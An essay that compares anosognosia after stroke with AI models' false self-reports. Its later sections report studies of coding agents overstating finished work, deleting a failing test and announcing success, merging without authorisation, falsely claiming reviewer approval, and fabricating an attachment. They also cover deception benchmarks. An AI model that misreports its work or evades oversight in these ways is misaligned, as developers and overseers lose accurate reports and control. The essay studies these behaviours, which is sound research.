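Records can also improve forecasts. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models records of their own measured behaviour under some conditions, the correlation between their forecasts and their measured behaviour under other conditions rose from 0.04 to 0.19. But a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same records, so the models had no advantage in predicting themselves. Using the average measured behaviour of the other models as the forecast gave a higher correlation, 0.53, without consulting the model in question. This average is least useful where models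 differ most, and its correlation was −0.09 on one set of tests of whether agents follow a company's policies.

Further training can also correct how a model identifies itself. In Krishna and Jain's tests, the rate of outright misidentification fell from 61% to 11% between two versions of Kimi and from 74% to 14% between two versions of Qwen. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers strengthened the training on identity, but call this speculation. In Kim and Moon's study, however, training barely helped models predict which unfamiliar tasks they would find hard.

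### A self-image that was never accurate

A patient with Alzheimer's disease who says that her memory is good was once right. But a model that names the wrong developer was never made by that developer, and GPT-5 never worked at the speed it predicted. Errors about the date are a partial exception, because the year a model implies through its verb tenses was roughly correct when its training text ended, although the finished model did not exist yet.

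The closest match to the petrified self comes from an attempt to correct how models assess themselves. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so each partly described "the model it used to be". Measuring them again and repeating the training would help only if each round changed their behaviour less than the one before.

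## What unawareness costs, from patients' falls to AI agents

A patient who believes that her paralysed leg works may get out of bed and try to walk on it. *Risk-Taking Behaviour and Executive Functions* (Yelnik, Dekimèche and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the records of 108 people in a Paris rehabilitation department after a recent stroke. None could walk alone on arrival. During their stay, 13 of the 16 patients with anosognosia fell, compared with 12 of the other 92.

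### Separating unawareness from the rest of the stroke

Patients with anosognosia often also have large strokes, lost sensation and neglect, any of which could make them fall. After adjusting for length of stay, everyday independence, lost sensation and loss of half the visual field, Yelnik and colleagues found that anosognosia still multiplied the odds of falling by 16. The odds are the chance of falling divided by the chance of not falling, so multiplying them by 16 would raise a 13% chance of falling to about 70%. With so few patients, this estimate is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.4 to 106.7, which would raise the same 13% chance to anywhere from 26% to 94%.

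Nearly half the patients with neglect fell too (15 of 32), but neglect was no longer a significant factor after the adjustment. It probably still matters, because in a study described by Hauss for the Kessler Foundation, an American rehabilitation charity, patients with neglect were 44% more likely than others to fall during inpatient rehabilitation.

Byrd, Strang and colleagues (2023), in *Anosognosia for Hemiplegia and Falls After Stroke*, measured anosognosia with the VATAm questionnaire and found no significant relationship with falls. The Paris study, which did find a link, counted patients as having anosognosia if they were receiving rehabilitation for it, so some falls might have prompted the diagnosis, which would exaggerate the link.

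Patients do not always become more careful after repeated falls. Inoue, Otaka and colleagues (2023), in *Discrepancies in perception of fall risk*, asked 426 stroke patients in a Japanese hospital how worried they were about falling during 16 activities. Each patient's physiotherapist rated the same activities, and totals could range from 16 to 64. Among patients who never fell, the median gap between the two totals shrank from 3 points at admission to 0 at discharge. Among the 43 who fell more than once, it was 10 points at admission and still 9 at discharge. The belief-updating account would predict this, but the study did not measure anosognosia. A physiotherapist who knew that a patient had fallen twice might also have rated the danger higher, which would have kept the gap from shrinking.

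### Lost time and poorer recovery

Unawareness can harm patients before they reach a hospital. A clot-dissolving drug can limit the damage from many strokes, but doctors must give it within about four and a half hours of the first symptoms. *Stroke and Falls* warns that some patients arrive late, after a fall, because they have not noticed their weakness.

Sabau, Bungau and colleagues (2019), in *Legal medicine implications in fibrinolytic therapy of acute ischemic stroke*, describe an 87-year-old woman who collapsed at home. She was alert and knew where she was, but she was unaware that her left side was paralysed and could not say when she had collapsed. Nobody had seen her well since the previous evening, so her doctors did not consider a clot-dissolving drug, although her scan and blood tests did not rule it out. She later died. Her family complained, saying that she had reached the hospital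 in less than two hours. They had assumed that a conscious patient would know what had happened to her. The complaint failed because nobody could establish when the stroke began. Many people who collapse alone cannot give a time either, so anosognosia may not have been why she went without the drug.

Unawareness can also interfere with recovery. Byrd, Jablonski and Vance, in *Understanding Anosognosia for Hemiplegia After Stroke*, report that some patients refuse rehabilitation altogether, which makes sense if they think nothing is wrong. The *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* links unawareness to longer stays, less therapy and poorer recovery, and reports that the link with poorer recovery holds after adjusting for stroke severity and neglect.

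The Copenhagen study of 566 patients tried to measure the effect of anosognosia itself. Pedersen, Jørgensen and colleagues (1996), in *Frequency, Determinants, and Consequences of Anosognosia in Acute Stroke*, found that it predicted a score 11.5 points lower at discharge on the Barthel Index, a 100-point scale of everyday independence. Survivors with anosognosia were also less likely to go home to live independently. But patients with anosognosia were 4.4 times as likely to die in hospital, which is difficult to attribute to a false belief about an arm. Anosognosia was probably partly a sign of brain damage that the severity scale had missed, and that damage could also explain some of the lost independence.

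A small comparison avoids part of this problem. *Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke Rehabilitation* (2001) examined 46 patients about a month after their strokes. Patients with anosognosia after right-hemisphere damage mostly had large strokes, lost sensation and neglect, while those with anosognosia after left-hemisphere damage mostly had small strokes and no sensory or attentional deficits. Yet in both groups, patients with anosognosia had not retained safety measures when they left rehabilitation, and they later needed help with daily activities. This suggests that unawareness does some harm by itself, although only about four patients in the left-hemisphere group had anosognosia.

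### Care that does not rely on the patient's judgement

Hospitals often depend on patients to ask for help, but a patient who sees no danger will not ask. Staff could stop such patients from walking alone, but patients have to practise moving to recover their balance. In the Paris department, the team assesses each patient's physical abilities and behaviour on admission. It then decides whether the patient may walk alone, with someone watching, or only with physical help, and reviews the decision at least once a week. Yelnik and colleagues suggest treating anosognosia as a multiplier of the other risks. Poor balance, for example, is more dangerous when patients are unaware of it, because they may set off alone instead of waiting for a nurse.

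The Japanese hospital gave high-risk patients wristbands, supervised them when they moved or used the toilet, and handed out pamphlets on preventing falls. The gap in the repeat fallers' ratings remained despite the pamphlets, so information alone was not enough for them. Supervision also has to cover the times when no therapist is present, because most falls in the study Hauss describes happened in the patient's own room.

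These arrangements fail if staff do not notice the unawareness. Byrd and colleagues found that clinicians had recorded all their patients as aware of their physical limitations, which was wrong. They recommend adding part of the VATAm to routine assessments.

### How an agent's false report becomes a loss

When an AI agent misjudges itself, it usually harms the person who relies on its report. A doctor who believed a model's description of an X-ray it never received, for example, might treat a disease the patient did not have.

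*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens in software development, using SWE-chat, a public collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. In one case, an agent sent off a fix for a live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". It relied on a real result, but that result was for an older version of the code. Later checks found that the old version was still running and the new one had not started.

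A developer who believed this report would have had no reason to check which version was running. If the original fault then reappeared, they might have concluded that the fix did not work and started rewriting code that had never run.

In another case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the work to the project's main repository, while the pull request was linked to a contributor's separate copy. The developer noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent's next upload also went to the wrong place before it found the correct destination.

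These two agents had done real work, unlike the ones that claimed to have read files they never opened. Their reports are more convincing because the developer can see genuine tests and uploads. Of the 339 disputed claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, while 4% misreported whether or when an action had happened, or what it had changed.

A false report can also mislead the next agent. One agent added four files to a list of six pending tasks and reported that there were now 14. It also wrote the wrong total into a file that recorded the project's state. Agents that resume a long project depend on such records, so an error in one can outlast the conversation that produced it. The developer happened to question the number, and the agent corrected the file.

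### What false reports cost in real use

Yang and colleagues studied 286 cases where a developer challenged an agent's claim and the agent admitted the error or corrected it. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the developer and 12.71 minutes. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.57 minutes, but one case in ten took more than 32 minutes.

These minutes cover the agent's responses and tool use but not the time between an agent's message and the developer's next one, so they understate the time people lost. But they also include time spent finishing or repairing the work, some of which would have been necessary even if the first report had been accurate. They exclude reports that nobody challenged, which could be the most damaging.

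Developers expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. Some of that frustration was probably about the broken software rather than the report.

How common false reports seem depends on what researchers count:

| What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Transluce's own coding sessions with severe overselling of success | 0.1% |
| SWE-chat sessions with severe overselling of success | 1.8% |
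| SWE-chat work reports with at least one false or unsupported claim | 37.2% |
| OverclaimBench runs in which the agent falsely claimed a complete review | 35.9% |

The first two figures come from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which Transluce published in August 2026. Its 8,600 sessions came from SWE-chat and Transluce's own work. The rate of about 2% is for SWE-chat alone, and the rate across both collections was about 1%.

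Transluce called a case severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight to production. Yang and colleagues counted any claim that the records contradicted or did not support, and found at least one in 162 of 435 reports (37.2%). A miscounted list would meet their definition but not Transluce's. Both studies drew on SWE-chat, so most of the difference between Transluce's 1.8% and Yang and colleagues' 37.2% must come from these definitions.

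Benchmarks produce higher rates of serious misreporting than real sessions partly because researchers design them to. OverclaimBench, for example, uses deliberately tedious tasks, while real sessions include many small jobs that leave little to misreport. Benchmark designers also know what a complete job would look like, whereas a judge reading a real session may miss a false claim if the record doesn't show whether it is true. But a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which would lower benchmark rates. Transluce studied real sessions partly to avoid that problem.

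The harm to the user can be the same whether or not the agent knows about the problem. In one of Transluce's examples, an agent converting a set of tests deleted one that was failing. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning but then announced "Integration Tests Converted" with a tick, so someone who read only the announcement would not have known that a test was missing.

### Safeguards for agents

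An outside check helps only if it tests the claim itself. In the two cases above, the tests and the health result were genuine, so software that looked only for a pass would have accepted both reports. Comparing the version in production with the version containing the fix would have exposed the first error, and looking at the pull request would have exposed the second.

Agents can make such checks easier by attaching evidence to their claims. Yang and colleagues recommend that an agent claiming success state which version the claim applies to, the test conditions, the supporting record and anything still unchecked. In one case, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in, then assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. If the agent had mentioned the stand-in, the user would have known that nobody had tested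 a real start. Agents could satisfy a rule against false claims by saying less, so Yang and colleagues also want evaluations to penalise reports that leave out real progress.

Another model can compare the report with the transcript. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra and uses their list of common errors. For every 100 false or unsupported claims in real reports, it caught about 87 and wrongly flagged about nine sound ones. The same model, when simply asked to find unfaithful claims, caught about 60 and wrongly flagged about 16. The comparison may overstate the detector's advantage, because its designers also labelled the claims. Training agents to satisfy the detector could also teach them to evade it.

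Checks on reports come too late if the agent has already done something irreversible. Limits on what an agent may do apply before it acts, like the Paris team's decisions about which patients may walk alone. A developer can let an agent edit a copy of the code freely but require a person's approval before any change reaches production. The permission system has to enforce this limit, because agents do not always respect instructions or reviews. Transluce found severe cases of agents weakening oversight in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. Some agents merged changes without authorisation, and some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

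Such limits slow the work, just as supervision slows a patient who could safely walk alone. Developers could relax the limits for particular kinds of task once an agent's past reports on those tasks have matched the records, without asking the agent whether it is ready.

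## Where the comparison fails

A hospital can supervise a patient, and a developer can restrict an agent, without knowing why the self-reports are wrong, but they need to know the cause to correct the reports. Anosognosia is only one possible model of that cause, and other descriptions sometimes predict the behaviour of AI systems better.

### Something lost, or something never there

Anosognosia follows a loss: before the stroke, the patient could move her arm and would have noticed if it didn't move. Izawa and colleagues argue that the damage in patients affects monitoring circuits that used to work, whereas language models "likely never developed them". That is too strong as a general claim, since Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" found something like a check of output against intention. But it fits the models Izawa and colleagues tested, which could not reliably report their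 precision even before quantisation.

Cold water in the ear briefly restored Mrs M.'s awareness, so whatever she needed for it must have survived the stroke. No quick intervention can restore an ability that a model never had, but some models have abilities they fail to use. When Tsui added "Wait" after an error, models corrected many mistakes they would otherwise have left. This prompt is closer to the cold water than to training, because it works immediately and teaches the model nothing.

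Researchers have also removed a working monitor from an artificial system. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) describes a system built with a separate self-model, which its confidence ratings depended on. Without the self-model, the system performed its task as before, but its confidence stayed constant whether it succeeded or failed. This case is closer to the monitoring account than an overclaiming agent is. But ordinary language models have no separate self-model to remove.

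### How long a false belief lasts

A patient who denies her paralysis can act on that belief long after the interview, for example by trying to get out of bed and walk, whereas a model's false claim about itself may depend on how someone worded the question.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models, from the Llama and Gemma families, on factual questions. When a model got a question wrong, they asked again without adding information, using paraphrases, different instructions and different amounts of randomness in the model's choice of words. With ten paraphrases per question, the models gave the right answer at least once for 62% of the questions they had first got wrong. For 36%, they were confidently wrong every time. When one of the instructions allowed "I don't know", that share fell to 4%.

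So most of these errors were not fixed beliefs, though "at least once" is an easy standard to meet. For a typical question in the 62% group, only about 13% to 17% of the paraphrases produced the right answer, so the error came back most of the time. The questions were also about the world, and models' false claims about themselves may be more or less stable than these errors.

Confidence ratings also depend on wording. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that switching between equivalent prompts moved 4.0% to 9.1% of answers across an 80% confidence threshold. But some errors were more persistent, with four of nine errors by a DeepSeek model recurring in all three additional attempts at the question.

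Many patients resist argument better than models do. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models that changed their answers under persuasion started with an average confidence of 4.2 out of 5 and became less confident each round until they changed. But some of a model's beliefs are firmer than others. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how well each belief would persist across the model's other beliefs. Among beliefs a model held with equal probability, the less stable ones usually shifted more when users challenged them. False self-estimates can also guide a model's actions, at least within a conversation, as they did in the contract game.

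### One patient, many copies

A patient has one body and one history, but a developer can run the same model in thousands of conversations at once, and the copies may contradict each other. In OverclaimBench, the same model reported in some runs, but not in others, that it had left files unopened. Neurologists can compare the brains of patients with and without anosognosia, but a model has the same weights in its honest runs as in the others, so the difference must come from the conversation or from chance.

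Most people with a paralysed limb do not have anosognosia, but in OverclaimBench every model misreported most of its incomplete reviews. A failure that common is more likely to come from the way models are normally built than from a fault in a few of them.

Other tests find less overclaiming. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday errands in simulated apps, such as sending emails and returning purchases, with added pressures such as a broken tool or a notice from an authority. The share of runs with a misleading report ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 5 also had the lowest rate in OverclaimBench, but that rate was 59% of incomplete reviews. The difference may partly be because a failed errand often produces an error message, while an unopened file leaves no trace in the transcript.

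### Whether a model can be "unaware"

Calling someone unaware suggests that they could have been aware. A fuel gauge stuck on "full" gives a wrong reading, but nobody would call it unaware of how much fuel is left.

Some philosophers would say that a language model differs from the gauge if it represents its own states and uses these representations to guide its behaviour. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, calls this a "lightweight account" of introspection and argues that it leaves out what is essential. If Zakharova is right, a model would not be introspecting even if it described its limits perfectly, and there would be no lost or missing awareness to explain if it described them badly. More experiments may not settle the question. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes over models' abilities to much older disagreements about the nature of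 language and thought.

One reply is to use "unaware" only for a measurable mismatch between a self-assessment and an independent check. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) tests for such a mismatch by asking a model whether a certain edit to a prompt would change its answer, then running the model on both versions to check its prediction. The VATAm questionnaire for anosognosia also measures only a mismatch.

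Under this definition, the word "unaware" no longer explains anything. When we say that a patient doesn't call the nurse because she is unaware of her paralysis, we mean that she lacks a piece of knowledge, and we can predict that she will also refuse therapy and plan to drive home. If "unaware" means only that an agent's report contradicts its transcript, saying that the agent misreported because it was unaware just repeats the observation. An explanation would have to name a cause, such as missing information, a failed comparison or a habit learned in training. *Missing the Subject* raises a similar problem for the lightweight account, under which it is unclear what we could infer about a model's other abilities from its success at "introspection".

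### Agents that noticed a problem and approved the work

*A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, a May 2026 study by the psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui, proposes that some AI failures resemble anosodiaphoria (indifference to a known deficit) more than anosognosia. The study used four long documents, including a fund prospectus and a software licence, each with four contradictions between distant sections. One clause in the licence, for example, sent all disputes to arbitration, while another gave a Tokyo court exclusive jurisdiction over termination.

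Either a single agent reviewed the whole document, or the software assigned different sections to five agents and combined their work into one report. The study tested ten model configurations, with 40 five-agent reviews of the flawed documents for each. It also gave the five agents clean versions, to see how often they reported contradictions that were not there. The table shows half of the configurations:

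| Model | Contradictions missed by one agent | Missed by five agents | False alarms by five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.6% | 94.4% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with reasoning | 23.1% | 73.8% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 98.8% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.6% | 98.1% | 0% |
| Grok-4 | 21.2% | 100% | 0% |

Most of this loss needs no psychological explanation, because agents that each review only a section or two can't easily find conflicts between sections. An audit later found that the section labels given to the agents had not matched the documents. Fukui corrected the labels and repeated part of the experiment on two documents, using Opus 4.7 without reasoning. Detection still fell from 87.5% to 15.0%.

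The case for anosodiaphoria rests on individual runs. In one, Opus 4.7 missed all four contradictions in the licence, but when the software prompted each agent for private notes during the work, one wrote that the contract was "mutual on the surface and ran one direction underneath". The final report approved the team's work, and the agents' closing remarks were about the quality of the result and whether they had been fair to an absent colleague. Fukui argues that this cannot be anosognosia, because the agents had recognised the problem. It does not look like flattery either, since there was nobody to please.

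Fukui calls the term "a behavioral analogue, not a diagnosis", and does not claim that a mechanism has been found or that a model has a brain lesion or emotions to lose. The paper also gives no rate for the behaviour. Fukui tried to detect it with three versions of an AI judge, but only 17% to 50% of the reports they flagged were real cases, and a keyword search also failed.

The private notes are only limited evidence that the agents noticed the contradictions. They describe a contract that favours one party throughout, and an agent can notice that without noticing that two clauses contradict each other. The comparison with patients is also loose, because patients with anosodiaphoria are indifferent to their own impairment, whereas these agents were reviewing someone else's document. If the agents did know about the contradictions, the omission would also fit what *AgentDecept* calls concealment,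 which is leaving a known, important fact out of a report that implies completeness. Asking the agents for every problem they had noticed would help distinguish indifference from concealment, because an indifferent agent should list the contradictions, while an agent that was hiding them might not.

### Hallucination, confabulation, hypnosis and overconfidence

"Hallucination" is the usual word for a model's false statements. *Confabulation* (2024) reports that some people prefer "confabulation" because it does not imply that a model has sensory experiences. Neither word predicts much in ordinary use. Kim and colleagues found that only 35% of 91 papers on hallucination defined it as a confident or plausible error.

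Kim and colleagues define "confabulation" more precisely, as an error that no rewording corrects. They predict that correcting such errors requires new information, while simpler fixes should work for other errors. But the clinical meaning does not depend on whether the false account can be corrected.

Models shown their mistakes do not always invent excuses, although the clinical meaning of anosognosia suggests they will, and o3 did so for its wrong prime number. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers told six models the true answers and asked them to explain their reasoning. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 criticised itself most, often mentioning stereotypes. Its self-criticism sounded insightful but was no sign of good judgement, because it had been the least accurate model and the most confident.

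In *Automatic minds*, Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani (2025) compare language models with people under hypnosis. They argue that in both, fluent responses arise automatically, monitoring is weak or unreliable, and an immediate suggestion can override stable knowledge. If so, false self-reports should follow cues in the prompt. Some do. For example, descriptions of missing images became more common when the prompt gave a false count of attachments. A hypnotised person told that his arm is too heavy to lift can correctly predict that he will fail to lift it, without knowing anything else about himself. A model may likewise predict its own behaviour accurately because of a hint in the prompt.

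Hypnosis is a poorer match for agents that claim to have read every file when nobody has suggested that they did. It also only temporarily changes a person who normally monitors himself well, so the objection about loss applies here too. Riva and colleagues first say that models have no supervisory layer, but later say that they have some poorly calibrated self-monitoring. The later description fits the evidence better.

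People can be overconfident without brain damage or a trance. If models are overconfident in the same way, inflated self-ratings should be widespread and shrink with feedback, and models should judge their own work leniently. Many results fit this pattern. For example, models' forecasts improved when Kim and Moon showed them their marked answers. Tsui argues that models learn their reluctance to correct themselves from human examples. But overconfidence alone does not explain why an agent that has opened one proof would report reading 240, since a person who did that would probably be lying.

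### The case for deception

The comparison with anosognosia fails when a system represents the truth but reports something else, because that system is not unaware. In one *AgentDecept* errand, an agent had to forward an email containing a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent created a text file with the original filename, sent it and told the user that it had sent the printable label. It had little reason to make a substitute unless it had detected the problem. It scored higher on task completion than an agent that admitted the failure.

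Cases this clear are unusual, so researchers need other ways to find out what a model represents. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) pressures a model to make a false statement, then queries it about the same fact three times without pressure. If the model consistently gives a different answer without pressure, the benchmark counts the original statement as a lie. A model that is wrong in both situations has made an error. The method still relies on answers to infer beliefs, and these answers can change with the wording of the question.

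A model's written reasoning is another source of evidence. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) studied agents that broke public promises in games and found little sign of awareness in the reasoning behind most of the 20,428 lies it scored. The researchers conclude that the agents were mostly pursuing their payoff without reflecting on the lie. But a model can use information that it doesn't write down, so reasoning that doesn't mention the lie is only weak evidence that the model didn't know it was lying.

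Whether a model is deceptive or unaware may also change with training. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents under standard conditions identified all their own deceptions. After being optimised for deception, they missed many, though they never labelled an honest statement as deceptive. They described their fabrications as "strategic necessities". The agents may have lost track of what was false, or they may have learned to deceive in their self-assessments too.

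### Tests that could separate the explanations

Researchers can change one condition at a time and see whether the false reports change with it. The explanations predict different patterns:

| Change | Missing information | Failure like anosognosia | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the incentive | Little change | Little change | False reports fall |
| Supply the evidence | The report improves | The false report often persists | The false report persists unless exposure is likely |
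| Attribute the work to someone else | Little change | Judgement improves | Judgement may improve |
| Damage a known ability | Forecasts fall after clear feedback | Forecasts stay high | Choices reflect the damage, but reports may not |

To vary the incentive, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,532 pairs of tasks for *DecepEval*. Both versions in a pair had the same facts and tools, but one added pressure, a reward, weak oversight or a conflict between goals. Across nine models and three kinds of task, the rate of behaviour judged deceptive averaged about 17% in the neutral versions and 59% in the versions with these additions.

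The averages hide large differences between models. On long tasks, Grok 4.5's rate rose from 3% in the neutral version to almost 100% with the added conditions, so those conditions account for nearly all of its false reports. Claude Opus 5's rate rose from 58% to 83%. Its high rate in the neutral version may mean that it lost track of the facts during a long task, or it may have kept habits rewarded in training, which no change to the prompt can remove. A low rate without an incentive is therefore good evidence against unawareness as the main cause, but a high one does not rule out deception. Larger inducements also do not always produce more deception. When Xu and colleagues combined four conditions in tool-use tasks, Opus 5 deceived less than with one, mainly because it refused more often.

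We can distinguish missing information from the other two explanations by supplying evidence. One sentence about the missing image was enough to change GPT-5.1's answers. But the evidence has to contain the relevant fact. In Kim and colleagues' comparison of 14 methods, the methods that gave models outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of the persistent errors they flagged, perhaps because the added material often lacked what the model needed. A stricter test would first have the agent list the files it had not opened. If it then claimed a complete review, we could rule out missing information.

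In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) varied who appeared to have written the code or taken the action that a model was rating. When a model rated code in a fresh conversation, its ratings separated working from faulty code almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. When it rated code in the same response that had produced it, the AUC fell to 0.89, mainly because the model rated faulty code too generously. In a simulation involving confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation and 0 when the leak appeared to be its own action.

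Telling a model that it had written something made little difference. The bias was strongest when the model had just produced the work itself, and was much weaker or absent when the researchers put someone else's work in the same position. An answer's position in the conversation, which Tsui's experiment could not separate from its author, therefore does not fully explain the bias. Patients also judge other people's paralysis better than their own, but healthy people favour their own decisions too, so this result does not distinguish anosognosia from ordinary bias.

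Damaging an ability that a model is known to have would come closest to reproducing the clinical condition. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) gives a suggestive example. After researchers disabled parts of a Llama model, it produced "Yes, I am familiar with the story of Cinder" before reaching a length limit. When it tried to tell the story, it produced "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." But the first response was only a claim to know the story, which a person with aphasia could also truthfully make.

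A better test would measure how well the model expects to perform. Researchers could choose an ability that the model judges accurately, damage it in one copy, and compare that copy's forecasts with those of an undamaged copy, before and after showing each its marked results. They could not make this comparison with a patient. If the damaged copy's forecasts stayed high despite clear feedback, while it still learned from feedback about other abilities, its behavior would closely resemble anosognosia. If its forecasts fell before it saw any results, it would seem to have some way of monitoring itself. Researchers would need to check that only the forecasts for the damaged ability fell, because general deterioration could lower them all.
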